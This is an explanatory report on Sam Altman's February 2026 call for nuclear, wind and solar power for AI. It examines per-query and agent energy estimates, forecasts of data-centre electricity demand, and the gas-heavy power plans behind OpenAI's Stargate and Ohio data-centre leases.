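# Sam Altman's February 2026 call for nuclear and other new power for AI

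## What Altman said in New Delhi

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In February 2026 he gave a public interview to The Indian Express in New Delhi, where he was attending the India AI Impact Summit, a meeting of governments and technology companies. He said that AI's total energy use was a fair thing to worry about and that "we" needed to "move towards nuclear or wind and solar very quickly". AI runs in data centres, buildings full of computers that draw electricity day and night, and OpenAI wants many more of them. His remark raises the questions of whether nuclear plants can be built in time to meet AI's growing demand for electricity and whether OpenAI buys the kinds of power he recommends.

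### The interview

The conversation was part of Express Adda, a series of live events. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) dates it to Friday 20 February. Anant Goenka, executive director of The Indian Express Group, asked the questions, and according to heise online's *Sam Altman* the audience then had a turn. The newspaper's video is billed as 40 questions in 60 minutes, or about a minute and a half each, and Outlook Business' *Sam Altman argues AI training is energy-efficient* places the energy exchange in a rapid-fire round. That format left little room to set out an energy policy. The exchange begins about 27 minutes into the video, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT water use claims are 'completely untrue'*.

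Altman's remarks on water and energy come from the Friday interview. He had also given a speech at the summit itself, on Thursday 19 February, and the two are easy to confuse. Newser's *Altman* pairs a photograph of the speech with quotations from the interview, and Fortune (2026) describes the interview as taking place onstage at the summit.

Altman first addressed water. He said that OpenAI's data centres used to rely on evaporative cooling, in which water carries heat away as it turns to vapour, but no longer do. He called the online claim that each ChatGPT query uses 17 gallons of water "completely untrue, totally insane". In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, quoted by Willison (2025), he put the average at 0.000085 gallons per query, one two-hundred-thousandth of the viral number. Even if Altman's figure were a thousand times too low, the viral claim would still be far too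 high. Reporters were more cautious than Altman about cooling. Fortune reported that the data centres behind ChatGPT were "largely" moving away from evaporation, and Abdullahi (2026), in *Sam Altman Calls AI Water Usage Claims ‘Totally Insane’*, adds that researchers expect the total resource use of AI infrastructure to rise.

Altman conceded that concern about electricity use was fair. "What is fair though is the energy consumption, not per query, but in total," he said, in Abdullahi's transcription. The reason he gave was how much AI the world now uses. His sentence about nuclear, wind and solar came immediately after.

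Power is the rate at which energy is supplied or used. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. One gigawatt running for all 8,760 hours of a year delivers 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy. A query uses a small amount of energy, 0.34 watt-hours on average by Altman's June 2025 figure. A data centre needs power continuously, and somebody has to build the plants and lines to supply it. Companies often state the size of a data centre as its IT capacity (GW-IT), the power it can supply to its computers. The site draws more than that from the grid because of cooling and electrical losses.

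Goenka also cited an earlier interview with Bill Gates and asked whether a single query uses as much energy as one and a half iPhone charges. According to TechRound, Altman replied, "There's no way it's anything close to that much."

Altman complained that critics compare the energy used to train an AI model, which is the computing that builds it, with the energy a human uses to answer one question. "But it also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, citing some 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time, plus the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He preferred to compare the energy a trained model uses to answer a question with the energy a human uses to answer the same question. Measured that way, he said, AI has "probably" already caught up with humans in energy efficiency.

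Altman's complaint about mismatched comparisons is reasonable, but his final test leaves out training on both sides, so the 20 years of food and the 100 billion ancestors don't affect the result. If they did count, they would also count toward ChatGPT's energy use, because it learned from text that people wrote. The test also compares energy per query, though he had just said that the fair worry was total consumption. AI could use less energy than humans on every answer while its total consumption kept rising because people asked it for more answers.

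Altman's other remarks in the interview suggest that he expects people to ask for more AI. *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026), an unofficial summary by Stellar Moments, reports that he imagined a world in which each of 8 billion people wants at least one AI chip working for them, and that he called the build-out the most expensive and complex infrastructure project the world has collectively taken on. Asked about Elon Musk's plan to put data centres in orbit, he called the idea "ridiculous" for now, because launching them costs too much relative to the price of power on Earth and nobody could repair a broken chip there.

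### What the three sources have in common, and what they don't

Nuclear plants, wind farms and solar farms all generate electricity without burning fossil fuel, but they differ in how reliably they can power a data centre through the night.

A plant's capacity factor is the share of its maximum possible output that it delivers over a year. A one-gigawatt solar farm with a capacity factor of 25 per cent delivers about 2.2 TWh in a year, while a one-gigawatt nuclear reactor with a capacity factor of 90 per cent delivers about 7.9 TWh. A headline that gives only the gigawatts doesn't show this difference. Plants also differ in when they can supply power. Engineers call electricity firm if it is available at any hour, whatever the weather. A reactor supplies firm power except when it shuts down for refuelling or repair. Wind and solar do not supply firm power alone, so a buyer who needs it adds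 batteries or a backup plant, or draws power from the rest of the grid.

Altman did not tell Goenka which kind of nuclear power he meant, and what "very quickly" could mean depends on the kind. All commercial nuclear plants today use fission, which splits heavy atoms. Most are large and built on site. Small modular reactors are fission reactors of up to about 300 megawatts that their makers intend to build largely in factories. Fusion, which joins light atoms, has not yet supplied a grid, and its developers still have to build a machine that generates more electricity than it consumes.

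A technology company that wants power from any of these sources usually signs a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to buy electricity from a named plant or supplier. The developer can borrow against the promised income, which can decide whether the plant gets built. The electricity a data centre uses need not come from the plant named in its contract. For example, a data centre with a solar contract can still draw on a gas plant at midnight.

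### How journalists changed the sentence

Abdullahi, TechRadar and Ammon News' *Sam Altman would like remind you that humans use a lot*, a repost of a report by the technology site TechCrunch, all give the same key words, "move towards nuclear or wind and solar very quickly". Read strictly, Altman offered a choice between nuclear and a combination of wind and solar. But grammar tends to be loose in speech, and he may just as well have been listing whatever alternatives to coal and gas came to mind.

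Fortune printed a different version, "nuclear, or wind, or solar [energy]", which presents three alternatives. Newser paraphrased Altman as saying that the world needs to ramp up all three rapidly. TechCentral.ie's *Altman pushes back on rumours about ChatGPT’s high water consumption* (2026), relaying CNBC, also used "and", referring to nuclear and renewable sources. These edits are small, but a company that builds only nuclear reactors would be doing what Altman called for in his spoken sentence, though not what Newser reported.

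Other writers specified who should do the work. Abdullahi wrote that Altman argued governments and companies should accelerate investment in the three sources. Gizmodo, whose coverage was much less friendly, took him to be handing the problem to the energy sector. The quoted sentence supports neither reading over the other, because its subject is "we", which could mean OpenAI, the AI industry or everybody. The ambiguity matters in practice because the choice of power plant may not be OpenAI's alone. Altman had told an interviewer the previous October that OpenAI does not operate its own data centres and leaves that to Microsoft, Oracle or others.

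Techzine's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman expects no space-based data centers this decade* is the least accurate account. It says Altman admitted that AI's total energy use is "worrying", when he had said that concern about it was fair. It also says he claimed that ChatGPT uses no more resources over its lifetime than an average human, but he compared only the resources each uses to answer one question.

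Altman gave no quantity of power and no date beyond "very quickly". He did not say who should pay, or ask for any law or subsidy. The video and several matching transcriptions are solid evidence of the view he chose to state in public that Friday, but the interview is very weak evidence of a plan, which would name plants and megawatts and include signed commitments to them.

### Reactions

The comparison with raising a child drew most of the attention, and hardly anyone argued about the power sources. Some people in the room laughed at the comparison, according to Fortune. Firstpost (2026) reported that social media users were split over the interview as a whole, with some applauding Altman for correcting misinformation about water and others accusing him of trivialising a complex issue.

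The best-known objection came from Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the Indian software company Zoho. He wrote on X that he did not want a world in which people "equate a piece of technology to a human being", and that technology should "quietly recede into the background". His objection is moral. He could accept every figure Altman has published and still object to counting the food a child eats as energy used in training. Altman had compared the energy that a person and an AI model use to answer a question, which does not amount to calling them equal in worth. But he used the word "train" for bringing up a person, and Vembu was not the only one who disliked it. Abdullahi, who reports the exchange, mentions no reply from Altman.

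Graham Barlow, TechRadar's AI editor, could see the argument but found it "reductive, and faintly cynical". His more practical complaint was that it avoided the question of whether billions of daily queries create a demand that nobody has had to plan for before. This is the criticism that bears most directly on electricity, and Altman had partly conceded it just before making the comparison. The summary at Stellar Moments defends the comparison as "genuinely useful" because it counts everything that goes into producing a human.

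In early September 2026, Altman returned to the public backlash against AI companies, and to water use, on the podcast Sources. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman on concerns over AI water use* (2026) reports his claim that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as one almond. Kanchwala's *Sam Altman Defends ChatGPT's Water Use* notes that he conceded the number might not be exact. At his earlier figure of 0.000085 gallons per query, 38,000 queries would use about 3.2 gallons, so the two statements are consistent if growing an almond takes that much water.

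### What he had said before

Altman had been saying for two years that AI would need far more energy. The sources he named kept changing.

On 16 January 2024, at a Bloomberg event during the World Economic Forum in Davos, Altman said that the need for energy would force more investment in technologies that can supply it, "none of which are the ones that are burning carbon" (Bloomberg Law, *Altman Says We Still Don’t Know How Much Energy AI Will Need*, 2024). He thought existing technologies would not be enough, saying "There's no way to get there without a breakthrough", according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Altman says at Davos future AI depends on energy breakthrough* (2024). He wanted fusion, or "radically cheaper solar" (Fortune, 2024) together with storage. He also wished the world would embrace fission. Reuters noted that he had personally invested $375 million in the fusion company Helion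 in 2021, so he had a financial stake in his forecast.

At a United States Senate hearing on 8 May 2025, Altman said that "the next decade will be about abundant intelligence and abundant energy" and that "the cost of AI will converge to the cost of energy" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025). He seemed to mean that AI can only be as plentiful as the electricity behind it. The AI researcher Sasha Luccioni objected within days in *AI Doesn’t Need More Energy* (2025). Luccioni traced the claim to Silicon Valley's pursuit of systems that can do any task a human can, and argued that AI needs less concentration of political power.

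Despite the talk of abundance, his written statement to the committee said little about where the electricity would come from. *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025) lists energy among the things that growing demand requires, along with chips, training data and supercomputers, and declares that "Infrastructure is destiny", but it names no source of power. Senator Maria Cantwell had brought up Microsoft's agreement to buy fusion power from a company in Everett, Washington, and suggested that Altman might speak about it, but the written statement doesn't mention the agreement.

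At the hearing, unlike in the Delhi interview, Altman proposed a policy. Marshall's *Big tech warns electricity, NEPA bottlenecks threaten AI build-out* (2025) reports that he and a senior Microsoft executive told the senators that fixing infrastructure permitting would speed up the AI boom. Senator John Curtis of Utah also pressed both men on protecting ordinary electricity customers from the costs of rising demand, according to his office's *Senator emphasizes Utah as a destination for AI infrastructure*.

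His most specific answer came four months before Delhi, on 17 October 2025, in a live conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, transcribed as *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025). Cowen asked why the industry doesn't just make more GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. "Because we need to make more electrons," Altman said, meaning electricity. Cowen asked for the most likely short-term solution. "Short-term, natural gas," Altman replied, and he gave the same answer when Cowen asked what would at least ease the shortage. In the long term, he expected fusion and solar to dominate, but he could not predict the ratio between them.

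Cowen then wondered whether the public would reject fusion as long as people called it nuclear power. "Did I say the word nuclear?" Altman asked, and got a laugh. He thought adoption would depend on price. Fusion might struggle at the price of natural gas, but people would adopt it very fast at a tenth of that price.

In Davos, Altman called for a breakthrough and named no source that burns carbon. In October 2025 he told Cowen that the power would come from gas in the short term and from fusion and solar later. In Delhi he listed nuclear, wind and solar but not gas, and didn't say whether "nuclear" meant fission or fusion. These answers would be consistent if gas is a stopgap and the Delhi sentence describes where Altman wants the world to end up, but the phrase "very quickly" is hard to explain on that reading. If he meant fusion, he was calling for a fast move to a technology that had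 never supplied a grid. If he meant fission, he was putting first a source that he hadn't included in either his short-term or long-term answer to Cowen.

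## What measurements and forecasts say about AI's electricity use

Published figures from researchers and energy agencies mostly support Altman's view that the fair concern is AI's total energy use, not the energy used by a single query. A billion short chatbot answers a day would use about 1.4 per cent of the output of a one-gigawatt plant running continuously. Data centres as a whole used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and in the main forecasts their electricity use at least doubles by 2030. AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, may need hundreds of times more energy per task than a chat answer.

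### What one query uses

Altman said the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours (Wh) but didn't explain how the figure was calculated. In the passage Willison quotes, Altman compared it to running an oven for a little over one second. He didn't say which models the average covers, or whether it includes cooling and idle machines kept ready for users. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed a real number but pointed out that much was missing.

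In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) metered Google's machines while they served users. The median text prompt to the Gemini apps in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh. AI chips used 0.14 Wh of that, and the processors and memory around them used 0.06 Wh. Idle machines, cooling and electrical losses accounted for the rest. A narrower method, which counts only active AI chips at busy and efficient sites, gave 0.10 Wh for the same kind of prompt, less than half as much.

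Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours per Gemini text prompt is a median, while Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours per ChatGPT query is an average. A few very long requests can raise an average while hardly changing the median, so the two figures don't show that Gemini is more efficient than ChatGPT.

Still, 0.34 Wh looks about right for a short answer. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2026), in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, modelled large commercial services and got a median of 0.31 Wh, with half of their results between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to cover the same parts of the system. The five estimates for ChatGPT, Gemini or a comparable large service, including Altman's, are between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. A 2023 estimate of about 3 Wh per ChatGPT request, based on early analyst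 assumptions, is far above that range.

### Reasoning models and agents

A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Bahi estimates that a reasoning answer uses 4.7 Wh, about 14 times as much as a short chat answer, with a range from 1.1 to 34 Wh. Nine of the ten estimates behind the 4.7 Wh figure come from a single modelling study, so it is much less reliable than the chat figure. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites a result near the top of the range, 33.8 Wh for a long prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting.

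Researchers have directly measured the energy use of models that anyone can download and run. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that, for models scoring above 80 per cent on AIME, a competition mathematics exam, the chips used between 1.5 and 50 Wh per correct answer, a 33-fold range. Much of the extra energy used for reasoning comes from longer output. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports that, in tests on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, extended thinking produced 21 to 75 per cent more tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, while the energy per token changed by less than 1 per cent.

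Agents use even more electricity, because each step calls the model again, and the model reprocesses all the accumulated text. Bahi puts one coding-agent task at 150 Wh, equal to 440 chat answers. That figure comes from one analyst's usage logs, multiplied by an assumed amount of energy per token. Nobody outside the companies knows how much energy it takes to reprocess stored text, so the analyst tried values from 1 to 25 per cent of the energy needed to process new text, which gave results from 60 to 290 Wh. For a whole coding session, Bahi found two estimates, 41 and 600 Wh.

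One difficulty is that the amount of work in "an agent task" varies. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, gives several to tens of watt-hours (Wh) for agentic and reasoning tasks. She notes, however, that the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics and forecasts, assumes an agentic task involves only four to six calls to a model. The coding agent in *AgentStop* (2026) made as many as 50 to 60. Yet that agent, which ran a small model on a consumer device, used only about 3 Wh on each failed task, so the number of calls alone doesn't determine how much electricity a task uses.

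Failed tasks also complicate the accounting. In *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026), the model Mistral Small 24B finished every goal but got only 76 per cent of them right, so its energy use per finished goal was about a quarter lower than its energy use per correct one. The survey *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that there is no standard benchmark for agents' energy use.

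How a company runs its chips can affect energy use as much as the model does. A chip that serves many users at once divides its power use among all their answers. *Where Does the Energy Go?* reports that an agent working through its steps one at a time used 63 times more energy per token of output than a fully loaded server. The difference is probably smaller in practice because a commercial provider can use the idle time between steps for other customers' requests, but no provider has published measurements for its leading agents.

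### From queries to gigawatts

OpenAI reported in December 2024 that ChatGPT handled a billion messages a day. At 0.34 Wh each, that comes to 340 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day, or 0.124 TWh a year, about a seventieth of what one gigawatt delivers in that time. The number of messages has surely grown since then, but it would have to reach 71 billion a day to occupy the whole gigawatt. The same sum with Bahi's other values gives very different results:

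| Task | Energy per task | Average power for a billion tasks a day | Tasks a day that would use 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.014 GW | 71 billion |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 0.2 GW | 5.1 billion |
| Coding-agent task | 150 Wh | 6.3 GW | 160 million |

Bahi also works out an extreme case in which a billion people each delegate ten tasks to agents and get 20 chat answers a day. This use would draw about 63 GW, close to the average power of all the world's data centres in 2026. Bahi presents this as an illustration, not a forecast, and the evidence on agents is too thin to treat it as more. The calculation leaves out training and any future gains in efficiency.

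Google reported that the energy used by its median text prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026, the IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given task is falling at least tenfold a year across the industry. It calculates that simple AI text queries would use less than 4 TWh a year if they replaced every conventional internet search.

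But the tasks people give AI have changed. Moving from a chat answer to a 150 Wh agent task cancels out more than two and a half years of tenfold annual efficiency gains. The IEA reports that the electricity consumption of AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025, even though the electricity needed for a given task fell sharply. This increase is the best evidence that Altman was right to focus concern on total electricity use.

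### The arithmetic of raising a human

Altman compared AI's energy use with the energy it takes to "train a human." A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in about 2.3 kilowatt-hours daily, or about 17 megawatt-hours over 20 years.

Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took 30.84 million chip-hours on chips rated at 700 watts. If every chip ran at full power, that comes to about 21,600 MWh, roughly the energy in the food that 1,270 people eat by age 20. Leading models since then have very likely needed more.

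The comparison leaves out a lot on both sides. Food is a small part of the energy used to raise a child, which also includes heating a home, schooling, transport and the fuel farmers burn to grow the food. The figure for Llama excludes cooling, chip manufacturing and the experiments before the final run. Unlike a person, a trained model can also be copied to answer millions of people at once. Spread over a billion answers a day for one year, the 21,600 MWh used for training adds only 0.06 Wh to each.

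Altman's preferred test leaves out training. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 97 watts, so 0.34 Wh would sustain them for about 13 seconds. The energy for a reasoning answer would sustain them for about three minutes, and the 150 Wh for an agent task would sustain them for about an hour and a half. This comparison supports Altman's "probably" well, since many questions take a person longer than 13 seconds, and an agent that did a programmer's full day of work in one task would also use less energy than the programmer.

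Comparing AI's electricity use with the energy in people's food is of almost no use to a grid planner. Bahi estimates that a software developer's full day of using coding agents takes 2,150 Wh, nearly the same as the energy in the developer's food that day. But the developer eats with or without the agents, so only the agents add to the demand that power stations have to meet.

### How much data centres use

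The IEA estimates that data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, a rise of 17 per cent that matched its earlier projection. It expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3 per cent of global demand. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, gives a slightly higher figure, roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The research firm Gartner, whose numbers Bahi reports, expects 565 TWh in 2026 and more than 1,200 TWh by 2030.

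Most data centre electricity still goes to uses other than AI, such as websites, video streaming, company databases and file storage. The IEA expects consumption at AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, and the trade publication Enlit gives the agency's 2030 figure as 465 TWh. That implies about 155 TWh in 2025, or roughly a third of all data centre consumption, rising to about half in 2030. Gartner attributes 31 per cent of data centre consumption in 2026 to servers designed for AI. The two shares are close but measure slightly different things, because an AI server can sit in a data centre that mostly does other work.

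The most detailed account for the United States comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government-funded research centre. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 per cent of the country's electricity. Their central forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8 per cent. AI servers would use 55 per cent of the 2030 total, not counting the electricity needed to cool them. Smith and colleagues assume that training's share of AI servers' power was about 35 per cent in 2024 and will fall to about 20 per cent by 2030. If so, most of the new demand will come from inference, the computing done each time someone uses a model.

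The American increase alone is 457 TWh in six years. Supplying it would take about 58 one-gigawatt reactors at a capacity factor of 90 per cent.

### Counting chips

Smith and colleagues base their forecast on the number of servers and AI chips switched on at any time, which they estimate from market researchers' figures for annual shipments and assumptions about how long the machines last. They multiply the number of each type of machine by its average power, then add storage, networking, cooling and electrical losses.

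The average power is the delicate part. It depends on how often a server is busy and on how much it draws when it isn't:

average power = (power when busy × share of time busy) + (idle power × share of time idle)

The central case for 2030 assumes that AI servers doing inference are busy 20 per cent of the time and draw 20 per cent of their rated power when idle. A server that draws its full rating of 10 kilowatts when busy would then average 3.6 kilowatts. If both assumptions are raised to 30 per cent, the average is 5.1 kilowatts. Applying this change to inference nationwide raises the 2030 forecast from 649 to 782 TWh with the same number of chips.

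Data on either number are scarce. The 20 per cent idle figure comes from measurements at another national laboratory, but industry experts suggested to Smith and colleagues that it could be 50 per cent in commercial AI data centres, where operators keep machines ready to answer quickly. Their previous report assumed that inference servers were busy 40 per cent of the time. They halved this figure because experts told them that companies buy enough machines to handle the busiest hour.

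The chip counts are uncertain too. Market researchers have cut some forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half, while raising their revenue forecasts, because manufacturers are selling fewer but more powerful chips. The data don't show which country custom chips such as Google's end up in, so Smith and colleagues assign all of them to the United States. When every uncertainty is pushed in the same direction, low or high, their range for 2030 is 521 to 843 TWh, a difference equal to the yearly output of about 41 large reactors.

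### Counting connection requests

Developers tend to ask utilities for far more power than data centres are measured or forecast to use. IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed data centres in the United Kingdom could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand. Constantin's (2026) *Sam Altman says AI developers have fumbled at communicating the technology's benefits* reports that projects waiting for a grid connection in Denmark total roughly 60 GW, against a peak demand of 7 GW.

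These totals are almost useless as forecasts of consumption. A developer can ask several utilities for power and build only where the connection comes first, so the totals may count one data centre several times. They also include projects that will never get funding. Even finished data centres seldom use all the power requested for them. The IEA notes that operators often oversize their connections at first and fill the buildings with servers gradually.

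Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centres use around half of their connection capacity on average. Their figure of 649 TWh a year is an average draw of 74 GW, but serving it would take 148 GW of connections, so articles that cite 74 GW and 148 GW can be describing the same data centres. Utilities can still use connection requests to see where they may have to build lines, and a local grid can be short of capacity even if most of the projects in the national queue are never built.

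### Scenarios

The IEA's figures depend on assumptions, and the agency does not claim to know which of them will come true. The 1,000 TWh figure comes from its Stated Policies Scenario. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief, describes this scenario as including policies that governments have firmly developed, even if not yet in force, but not every pledge they have made. The agency also runs sensitivity cases that vary how quickly people adopt AI and how fast efficiency improves.

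Scenarios and chip counts are compatible methods, since a scenario starts from some estimate of equipment. According to Smith and colleagues, the IEA's 2025 report used an approach broadly like theirs but projected about 430 TWh for the United States in 2030, a third below their central figure. They attribute the gap to different assumptions about shipments of servers and AI chips. Replacing the IEA's US figure with theirs would raise the agency's 2025 projection for the world from 945 TWh to about 1,160 TWh, close to Gartner's.

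The forecasters also treat shortages differently. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) attributes its nearly unchanged 2030 outlook, despite booming investment, to waits for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and memory chips. Smith and colleagues don't model changes in the availability of grid power, so their forecast will be too high if chips arrive faster than the power to run them. The IEA says demand could be higher after 2030, once manufacturers have caught up.

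Better disclosure would settle some of these questions. Companies that design their own AI chips rarely reveal how many they have installed. Among the sources Bahi reviewed, only Google, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI had published figures per query, and Mistral's covered emissions and water but not energy. The IEA says there are no comprehensive statistics on how often or how intensively people use AI, and it has asked technology companies to report their energy consumption more systematically. OpenAI could answer much of the question about its own share by publishing how much electricity its computing used last year.

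## What contracts show about the power behind OpenAI's data centres

OpenAI's largest known data centre commitment is a 20-year lease in southern Ohio, where the developers plan to get about nine-tenths of the power from natural gas. They have named no nuclear, wind or solar plant for the site in their announcements. At some smaller sites, OpenAI's partners have promised solar, wind or batteries. In autumn 2026, the Ohio developer's filings still listed the campus as not under construction, so the gas plant is also only a plan.

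### Gigawatts announced and gigawatts running

The Statesman's *Explained* describes Stargate, the data centre programme of OpenAI and its partners, as a $500 billion joint venture that aims for 10 GW of AI data centres by 2029. It is part of a wider OpenAI plan to spend $1.4 trillion over eight years. In January 2026, a year after the launch, telecomlive.in's *After Microsoft, OpenAI makes a promise, tells Americans* (2026) reported that OpenAI was halfway to the 10 GW. That count must include sites that were still only planned, because OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote the same month that all the company's computing came to about 1.9 GW in 2025.

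In his September 2025 essay *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman said he wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, and that getting there would take years. At that pace, OpenAI would add 52 GW a year. Running at full load, this new capacity would use about 456 TWh annually, almost exactly what Smith and colleagues expect all American data centres to add between 2024 and 2030. The factory would produce the equivalent of the Ohio campus, which is supposed to take six years to build, in eight to ten weeks.

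The Stargate sites get their power in different ways. The oldest, at Abilene, Texas, was running by autumn 2025. Its developer, Crusoe, obtained a permit for about 360 megawatts of gas turbines, alongside a grid connection. In Michigan, the utility DTE Energy plans to serve a campus from its existing plants and from new batteries that the project pays for. In Wisconsin, Bisnow reports, OpenAI, Oracle and the developer Vantage are working with the utility WEC Energy Group on new energy projects and underwriting all the infrastructure investment. Vantage said in 2025 that those projects would include solar, wind and batteries.

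In New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* lists the site as under construction and projects that by the end of 2028 it will have the computing power of 5.1 million Nvidia H100s, which are chips from 2022. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so that number doesn't convert directly into gigawatts.

The second-largest of the recently announced data centres is planned for Georgia. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*, reported in July that OpenAI plans a 3.2 GW data centre there. The site is an industrial park of more than 1,000 hectares near Savannah, and OpenAI has contracted for the full 3.2 GW from the local utility, Georgia Power, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI намерена построить 3,2-ГВт ИИ ЦОД Project Camelia в Джорджии* (2026). Such a contract reserves power from the utility's whole fleet of plants, not from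 a particular one.

More detail would normally come from a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026) reported that OpenAI filed its papers confidentially with regulators in June 2026, so the public couldn't read them. The prospectus of SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord in Ohio, became public on 1 September and is the best substitute.

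### OpenAI's landlord

SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, began in 2019 as a renewable energy developer and turned to data centres in 2025. OpenAI is both its tenant and one of its owners. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it and SoftBank were investing $1 billion in SB Energy and that OpenAI had signed a 1.2 GW data centre lease. SB Energy raised more than $1.8 billion in a year from OpenAI, SoftBank and the investment firm Ares Management, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank-Backed Firm to File for IPO on Data Center Ambition* (2026). Altman reportedly holds a personal stake too.

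OpenAI also received warrants, which are rights to buy SB Energy shares at a set price. w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* puts their value at $3.6 billion when SB Energy issued them in January and $5.5 billion by the end of June. SB Energy accounts for them as a discount on OpenAI's rent. The warrants give OpenAI a stake in SB Energy's success and make the leases weaker evidence of what an unconnected tenant would sign.

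The prospectus shows that SB Energy has hardly begun its new business, as none of the data centres it lists was operating. Renaissance Capital's *SB Energy* quotes the prospectus as listing 8.8 GW-IT of data centres, of which 0.8 GW-IT is under construction and 8.0 GW-IT is "contracted but not yet under construction". The Ohio campus accounts for all of the 8.0 GW-IT. The other 0.8 GW-IT consists of 753 megawatts in Milam County, Texas, for OpenAI and a 50-megawatt site for SoftBank, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), an automated summary of the filing as of 19 November.

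The Milam County figure of 753 MW is well below the 1.2 GW that OpenAI announced in January. It covers only IT capacity, so cooling and electrical losses could explain some of the difference. They probably don't explain all of it, because SB Energy allows much less for them in Ohio.

SB Energy's spending plans are a bigger problem than its reported losses. It lost $3.21 billion on revenue of $138.7 million in the first half of 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026). But Quartr's figures for the first nine months show that nearly all of the loss came from revaluing warrants and paying staff in shares. Without these, the company lost $117 million. SB Energy expects to spend $176 billion over about six years, but it had only about $1 billion in unrestricted cash at the end of September. It hoped to raise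 $5 billion to $7 billion by selling shares, but in October The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reported that the sale might be delayed until 2027.

### The Ohio lease

The PORTS-Pike Technology Campus is planned for Pike County, beside and possibly on the site of the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant. The US government once enriched uranium there, raising the share of the type that splits easily, which reactors and weapons need. The long clean-up of the federal site is still under way. Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, wrote that it was unclear whether OpenAI's buildings would stand on the federal site, because SB Energy's applications to the state covered a little over 1,000 acres of private land nearby. The company's federal permit notice describes about 2,700 private acres.

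On 17 August 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would take about 8 GW-IT at the campus. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centre and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The companies expect the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and expect construction to continue through 2032. OpenAI will start paying rent only as finished capacity becomes available.

That term leaves SB Energy's lenders exposed, and Nvidia, which will supply all the AI hardware, has taken on part of their risk. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia will cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant is found. If SB Energy then had to sell the site for less than an agreed value, Nvidia would pay the difference, up to $105 billion. The guarantee covers the first 4.25 GW-IT. Nvidia may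 extend it to the rest, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank’s SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026), and if it declines, OpenAI must find another guarantor. Nvidia is also investing in SB Energy and already has a major stake in OpenAI.

The lease is good evidence that OpenAI wants the capacity. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* describes OpenAI's commitment as a "powerful demand signal" for investors, and Nvidia has provided a very large guarantee for roughly half of the capacity. The lease is much weaker evidence that the capacity will be built, because OpenAI made the project conditional on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing.

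The lease is also a contract for buildings, not a power purchase agreement. It commits OpenAI to pay for finished space but not, on any published account, to buy power from a particular plant. OpenAI said in its announcement that the first 800 megawatts will rely largely on existing infrastructure belonging to AEP, the local utility, and that later phases will need new grid-connected plants, "including natural gas generation".

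### Why reports say both 8 and 10 gigawatts

SB Energy (2026) explained the two figures in its release, where it promised at least 10 GW of new generation, "which results in 8 IT-GW of AI factory capacity". The computers get 8 GW, while the other 2 GW covers cooling, electrical losses and perhaps spare generation for when a turbine is down for repair.

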